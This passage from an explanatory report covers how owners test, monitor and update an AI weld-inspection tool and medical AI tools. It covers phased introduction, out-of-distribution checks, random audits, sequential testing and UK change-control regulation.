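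Shadow running tests the tool on the plant's real mix of films at no risk, but it can't show how inspectors respond to advice. Limited use can show this, but only roughly. A quarter of a year's films contains about 48 defective welds that the tool flags. Even if inspectors dismiss none of these flags, the zero-failure formula supports only an upper limit of 6% on the rate of wrong dismissals. At that rate, they would wrongly pass about 11 defective welds a year. Limited use can therefore reveal a serious problem, but the owner still needs the inspector trial.

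A shadow run can also show that a safeguard has little effect in practice. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), from the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, describes a shadow run of TORTUS, one of seven AI products in the project. TORTUS writes up medical consultations from speech. It had a filter for invented content and a guardrail against users who try to manipulate the model. Both worked in a virtual environment. With real consultations, the filter still worked but the guardrail had no significant effect, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the model.

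TORTUS also produced content outside its intended purpose in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails and 20% with them. That reduction is hard to reconcile with the finding of no significant effect, unless the two results concern different guardrails. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the companies did all the testing and analysis themselves.

Nuclear regulators' first sandbox reached similar conclusions about phased introduction. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* (2023) examined an AI system that helps engineers find defects in plant components. The participants proposed using it first as an adviser, which recommends components to inspect, and later as a supervisor, whose output determines which components go uninspected. Operators would gain experience on equipment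 with no safety, security or environmental significance. The pace would depend on how much authority the system has, how serious a failure would be, and whether the system continues to learn. The regulators stress that these findings are not formal positions.

Moving the tool from adviser to supervisor is a larger step than it looks, because while inspectors read every film, the plant's good record reflects their work as well as the tool's. That record gives little indication of how many defects the tool would miss alone. ONR and the Environment Agency recommend assuming, at each new phase, that the existing training data are inadequate unless someone shows otherwise.

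ONR suggested in 2026 that operators start with strict controls and relax those that experience shows to be unnecessarily burdensome. This works only if the designers allow for it, because a plant that dismisses half its radiographers when it introduces the tool can't easily return to the old method.

### Warning when an input is unfamiliar

A conventional program can catch some problems before the tool gives any answer by checking that each film is within the operating envelope: the wall is between 10 and 40 mm thick, the film comes from one of the three workshops, and its darkness is within the tested range. These checks are easy to review. Participants in the 2023 sandbox thought it would be difficult to train an AI system to recognise a failed camera or lamp, and wanted non-AI protection against such faults.

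Range checks look at one value at a time, so they overlook strange combinations. Suppose thicker walls usually give lighter films, with a correlation of −0.8 between thickness and darkness. A thick wall on a dark film may pass both checks even though the training data contain almost nothing like it. A *distance check* takes the correlation into account. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the thickness and darkness in standard deviations from their averages, and ρ is the correlation, the squared distance from the centre of the training data is

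(*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

A film that is 1.5 standard deviations thicker and 1.5 standard deviations lighter than average has a squared distance of 2.5, while one that is equally thick but 1.5 standard deviations darker than average has a squared distance of 22.5. If both values follow a normal distribution, 29% of ordinary films have a squared distance of at least 2.5, but only about 1 in 77,000 have one of at least 22.5.

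Developers can apply the same formula to the hundreds of values that a neural network computes from an image. A gap in the middle of the data, such as the missing walls between 25 and 30 mm, requires a different measure, for example the distance to the nearest training film.

A *learned detector* is a model that developers train to recognise ordinary inputs, or to distinguish them from examples of unusual ones. Such models can fail in surprising ways. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how likely any image was. The models rated photographs of house numbers as more likely than photographs of animals and vehicles.

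How well detectors perform depends heavily on how different the new inputs are. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) tested detectors on two collections of everyday photographs with different subjects. The best method gave a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher warning score than a familiar one more than 96% of the time, compared with 85% for earlier methods. On genetic sequences, the figure rose from 66% to only 77%.

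Even a good detector produces mostly false warnings if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 20 of the plant's 20,000 films a year are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of them while giving false warnings on 5% of the rest. The inspectors would see 18 genuine warnings and 999 false ones.

No detector can catch every kind of unfamiliar input. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee results better than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. A useful detector has to accept nearly all ordinary films, so it accepts a wide range of images. It will not flag a new source whose images all fall within that range. For example, a new welding method might leave a dangerous flaw that looks on film exactly like a harmless surface mark. The detector would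 accept the image because it already accepts images of such marks.

When a warning appears, the tool should withhold its probability and leave the inspector to read the film unaided. At a warning rate of 5%, about 19 of a week's 385 films would trigger a warning. If 40 do, something has probably changed at a workshop, even though no single warning proves it.

### When the truth arrives late

An owner can measure errors only after learning the right answers, which may take months and may come sooner for some cases than for others. Suppose the plant cuts out defective welds within a week of inspection, but confirms sound ones only at a pressure test six months later. In January, the tool, which is perfectly calibrated, gives 100 films a 20% probability of showing a defect, and 20 of the welds are defective. At the end of the month, the owner has results for only those 20. An owner who counted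 only these results would conclude that every weld given a 20% probability is defective. The owner should check January's predictions only after the results for all of that month's films have arrived.

For some tools, the correct answer may never be known. MHRA gives the example of Eye2Gene, which helps to identify inherited eye diseases. Few patients have these diseases, and genetic tests are often inconclusive. With so few confirmed diagnoses, it is difficult to decide what result should trigger action.

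In the meantime, the owner can monitor figures that need no reference answers. The weld tool flags about 115 films a month, so a count of 160 would be a reason to investigate. The cause might be a fault in the tool or a bad batch of welds, and the count alone doesn't show which. MHRA reports that workshop participants also considered the time users spend reviewing an output, and how much they edit it, as indirect signs of whether users still check it properly.

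Limits for such figures should depend on harm. In a large enough sample, a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 2.5% is statistically detectable, but the weld tool would still meet its claim. Each dangerous type of defect needs its own limit, as in the original claim. The MHRA found a similar need with DeepX AI, a skin cancer tool whose overall results could hide poor performance on some skin tones.

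### Why random audits are necessary

The plant's ordinary records are of little use for detecting the tool's misses, because examining flagged welds can't reveal defects in the welds it didn't flag. If the miss rate rose from 5%, the claimed limit, to 10%, confirmed flags would fall only from 190 to 180 a year, which is well within normal variation.

Inspectors read the unflagged films too and find some of the missed defects, but this creates another trap.

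| | Attentive inspectors | Inspectors who only glance at unflagged films |
|---|---|---|
| Defects the tool misses | 10 | 10 |
| Found by the inspectors and recorded as misses | 5 | 1 |
| Found by nobody | 5 | 9 |

As the inspectors become careless, recorded misses fall from 5 to 1, so the tool appears to have improved even though the number of undetected defects has nearly doubled.

The remedy is to take a random sample of the films marked sound and examine those welds by another method, such as ultrasound. The sample has to be random because people who choose for themselves tend to pick films that look suspicious, and the rate of missed defects in those can't be used to estimate the rate in the rest.

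A random audit of 1,211 of the 18,622 unflagged welds would find 0.65 defects on average, because only 10 of the unflagged welds are defective. The owner can find more by auditing doubtful films more often. Suppose 622 unflagged films have stated probabilities between 2% and 5%, and these include 6 of the 10 missed defects. Auditing half of these films and 1 in 20 of the other 18,000 also takes 1,211 examinations, but finds 3.2 defects on average, about five times as many.

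To estimate the yearly total, the owner counts each defect from the doubtful group twice and each defect from the other group 20 times, so a single find in the second group changes the estimate a great deal. The sample should still include that group because it contains the defects that the tool misses with the greatest confidence, and no other check covers them systematically.

### A test that permits repeated looks

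Owners want to check monitoring results every week. With an ordinary test, each check is another chance of a false alarm, just as repeated checks before acceptance give a bad tool more chances to pass. A *sequential test* is designed to account for repeated checks.

Suppose radiographers X-ray a different selection of four test pieces with known defects each week, using the workshop's normal equipment. The owner wants an alarm if the tool's miss rate on such defects rises above 5%, and chooses 15% as an example of a clearly unacceptable rate. The owner keeps a running score that starts at 1, multiplying it by 15/5, or 3, each time the tool misses a defect and by 85/95, or about 0.895, each time it finds one. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20.

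Five misses among the first 20 test pieces bring the score to 46, which is above the alarm threshold of 20. Four misses bring it to 14, so there is no alarm unless the misses came early enough to push the score past the threshold before it fell back.

If the true miss rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game. The chance that the gambler ever has £20 is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise the game would pay out more on average than the gambler put in. The false alarm probability is therefore at most 5% over the tool's whole life, however many times the owner checks. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved this result in 1939, and Abraham Wald developed sequential testing for industrial inspection during the Second World War.

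The alarm sounds sooner if the tool has become much worse. At a true miss rate of 15%, it takes roughly 50 test pieces on average, or three months. At 10%, it takes more than 300, or about a year and a half, so an owner who wants to catch smaller changes should choose a figure lower than 15% or X-ray more test pieces. The absence of an alarm does not prove that the miss rate is below 5%.

The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. If one bad exposure spoils all four films in a week, the score rises 81-fold at once, and the owner should check the X-ray equipment before concluding that the tool is at fault. Test pieces can reveal a fading source or a faulty scanner, but they contain no new kinds of natural defect, so the audits are still needed.

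### What an update does to the evidence

All of this evidence applies to one version of the tool. The sandbox run by ONR and the Environment Agency recommended locking the algorithm and controlling every modification, and considered continuously learning systems unlikely to be justifiable for safe operation. But a locked tool becomes outdated, for instance when a workshop buys a new X-ray source. The owner will eventually want to change the tool, and will need to know which evidence still applies after the change.

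| Change | What remains useful | What the owner has to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the weld tool | Test films that they haven't studied | Misses, false alarms, calibration and the flagging threshold |
| A supplier replaces the procedure assistant's language model | Test questions and reference answers | Everything measured with the old model, including how operators respond |
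| The owner changes the assistant's instructions | The same questions and answers | Errors, answer rate and citations |
| The plant revises its procedures | Questions whose answers are unchanged, after someone has confirmed this | Answers about the revised procedures, and a sample of the others |

Small changes can have large effects. In Moon's experiments, adding one line of instructions made the models decline far more questions. Adding a document can also affect answers to questions about other documents, because the search may retrieve the new text instead of the passage an operator needs.

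An update that performs better on average isn't necessarily safe. Suppose the old version of the weld tool misses 35 of 1,000 defective welds and the new version misses 30 of them. The new version finds 20 defects that the old one missed, but misses 15 that the old one found. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 25% of the time, so the test is weak evidence of any improvement. The 15 new misses are also in welds where inspectors may have learned to rely on the tool. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update can make an AI system more accurate but make its users' decisions worse, because the updated system makes errors they don't expect.

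Suppliers may change a language model without the owner noticing. Companies in MHRA's project said changes in other firms' underlying models can be difficult to trace to a particular event. The owner's contract for the procedure assistant should require the supplier to keep a fixed version available and announce its replacement. The owner can also ask the assistant the same 100 questions every night and investigate if the answers suddenly change.

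### Deciding how much to test again

ONR proposes proportionate revalidation because repeating every test after every change, though safe, would be slow and might discourage owners from fixing known faults. The owner first assesses whether a change could affect the inputs, data quality, the model's behaviour or any safety function that depends on the output, and then decides which tests to repeat. ONR also wants supplier contracts to provide for secure, traceable updates.

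Adelard warns that it is infeasible to predict the effects of a change to a trained model. That is an obstacle to this approach, because an assessment made in advance may rule out the test that would have revealed a problem.

The two views are compatible if the owner is selective only about time-consuming tests. Running a new version on 1,000 stored films takes a computer a few minutes, so the owner should repeat the whole test after any change to the model, even a minor one. The owner has to judge when to repeat the month-long inspector trial. If only the colour of the outline on the film has changed, the owner need not retest the model, but inspectors may respond differently. If the new version misses different kinds of defects, the earlier figure for how many of the model's misses inspectors catch no longer applies.

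The FDA lets makers settle some of these questions in advance. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), it explains how a maker can describe future changes when it first applies for authorisation. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, which have to keep the device within its intended use.
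2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the data, the pass criteria and what happens if a version fails.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and of how the protocol controls those risks.

A similar plan for the weld tool might allow retraining on new films from the three existing workshops. Each retrained version would have to pass the original test for misses and false alarms, and the plant would keep the previous version ready to reinstall. Films from a fourth workshop would be outside the plan, because the original claim doesn't cover them.

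Such a plan can let performance decline gradually. If each version's miss rate may be up to one percentage point higher than the last version's, five updates can raise it from 3% to 8% even though every version passes the test. The owner should therefore compare each version with the original claim. Frequent testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck, as repeated attempts do before acceptance, and reusing the same test films makes this worse.

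### British plans for medical AI

The UK had no formal rules for change control plans when the medicines regulator ran the second phase of its sandbox, AI Airlock, from April 2025. The most detailed plan in the project was for Safe Summarisation, an NHS tool that summarises patients' records when they leave hospital. It covered changes to the tool's instructions, the reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring itself. Each kind of change had its own triggers, required evidence and human approval.

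The tool's monitoring tracks measures such as invented content and completeness, and a new version is blocked if it fails checks on the same measures. This is sensible because monitoring shows how well the current version performs in use, which sets a realistic standard for the new one. But MHRA reports that automated measures can't replace clinicians' judgement, and that having one language model assess another is not sufficient assurance on its own.

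The project also found that the type of technical change doesn't determine its importance. Replacing a language model with another from the same family may be a minor change, but replacing it with one that reasons differently may be a major one. Removing the step in which a clinician confirms DeepX AI's output might completely change the risk without changing the software. The equivalent for the weld tool would be to stop reading the films it doesn't flag. MHRA states that the report is not formal guidance.

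The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (September 2026) proposed changes to the rules. Several of its 44 recommendations concern evidence gathered while a tool is in use. According to Mondaq, recommendation 6 would introduce change control plans with limits on what each may cover, recommendation 18 calls for clear and, where appropriate, standardised ways to report performance and safety, and recommendation 28 would have contracts allocate responsibilities between manufacturers and healthcare providers.

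The Commission also supports staged authorisation, which would let patients benefit from a promising tool under controlled conditions while evidence accumulates. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* compares this to a learner driver's L-plates, with health professionals trying out new tools under close supervision. It adds that the regulator could withdraw approval from a product that stops working effectively.

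The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports. The regulator promised draft guidance on managing changes by December 2026, and a full timetable should follow by spring 2027. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that acceptance does not immediately change the law. Separate draft regulations already include change control plans, but MHRA notes that these plans apply only to devices that an independent approved body must assess. Makers of the lowest-risk devices, which need no such assessment, could not use them.
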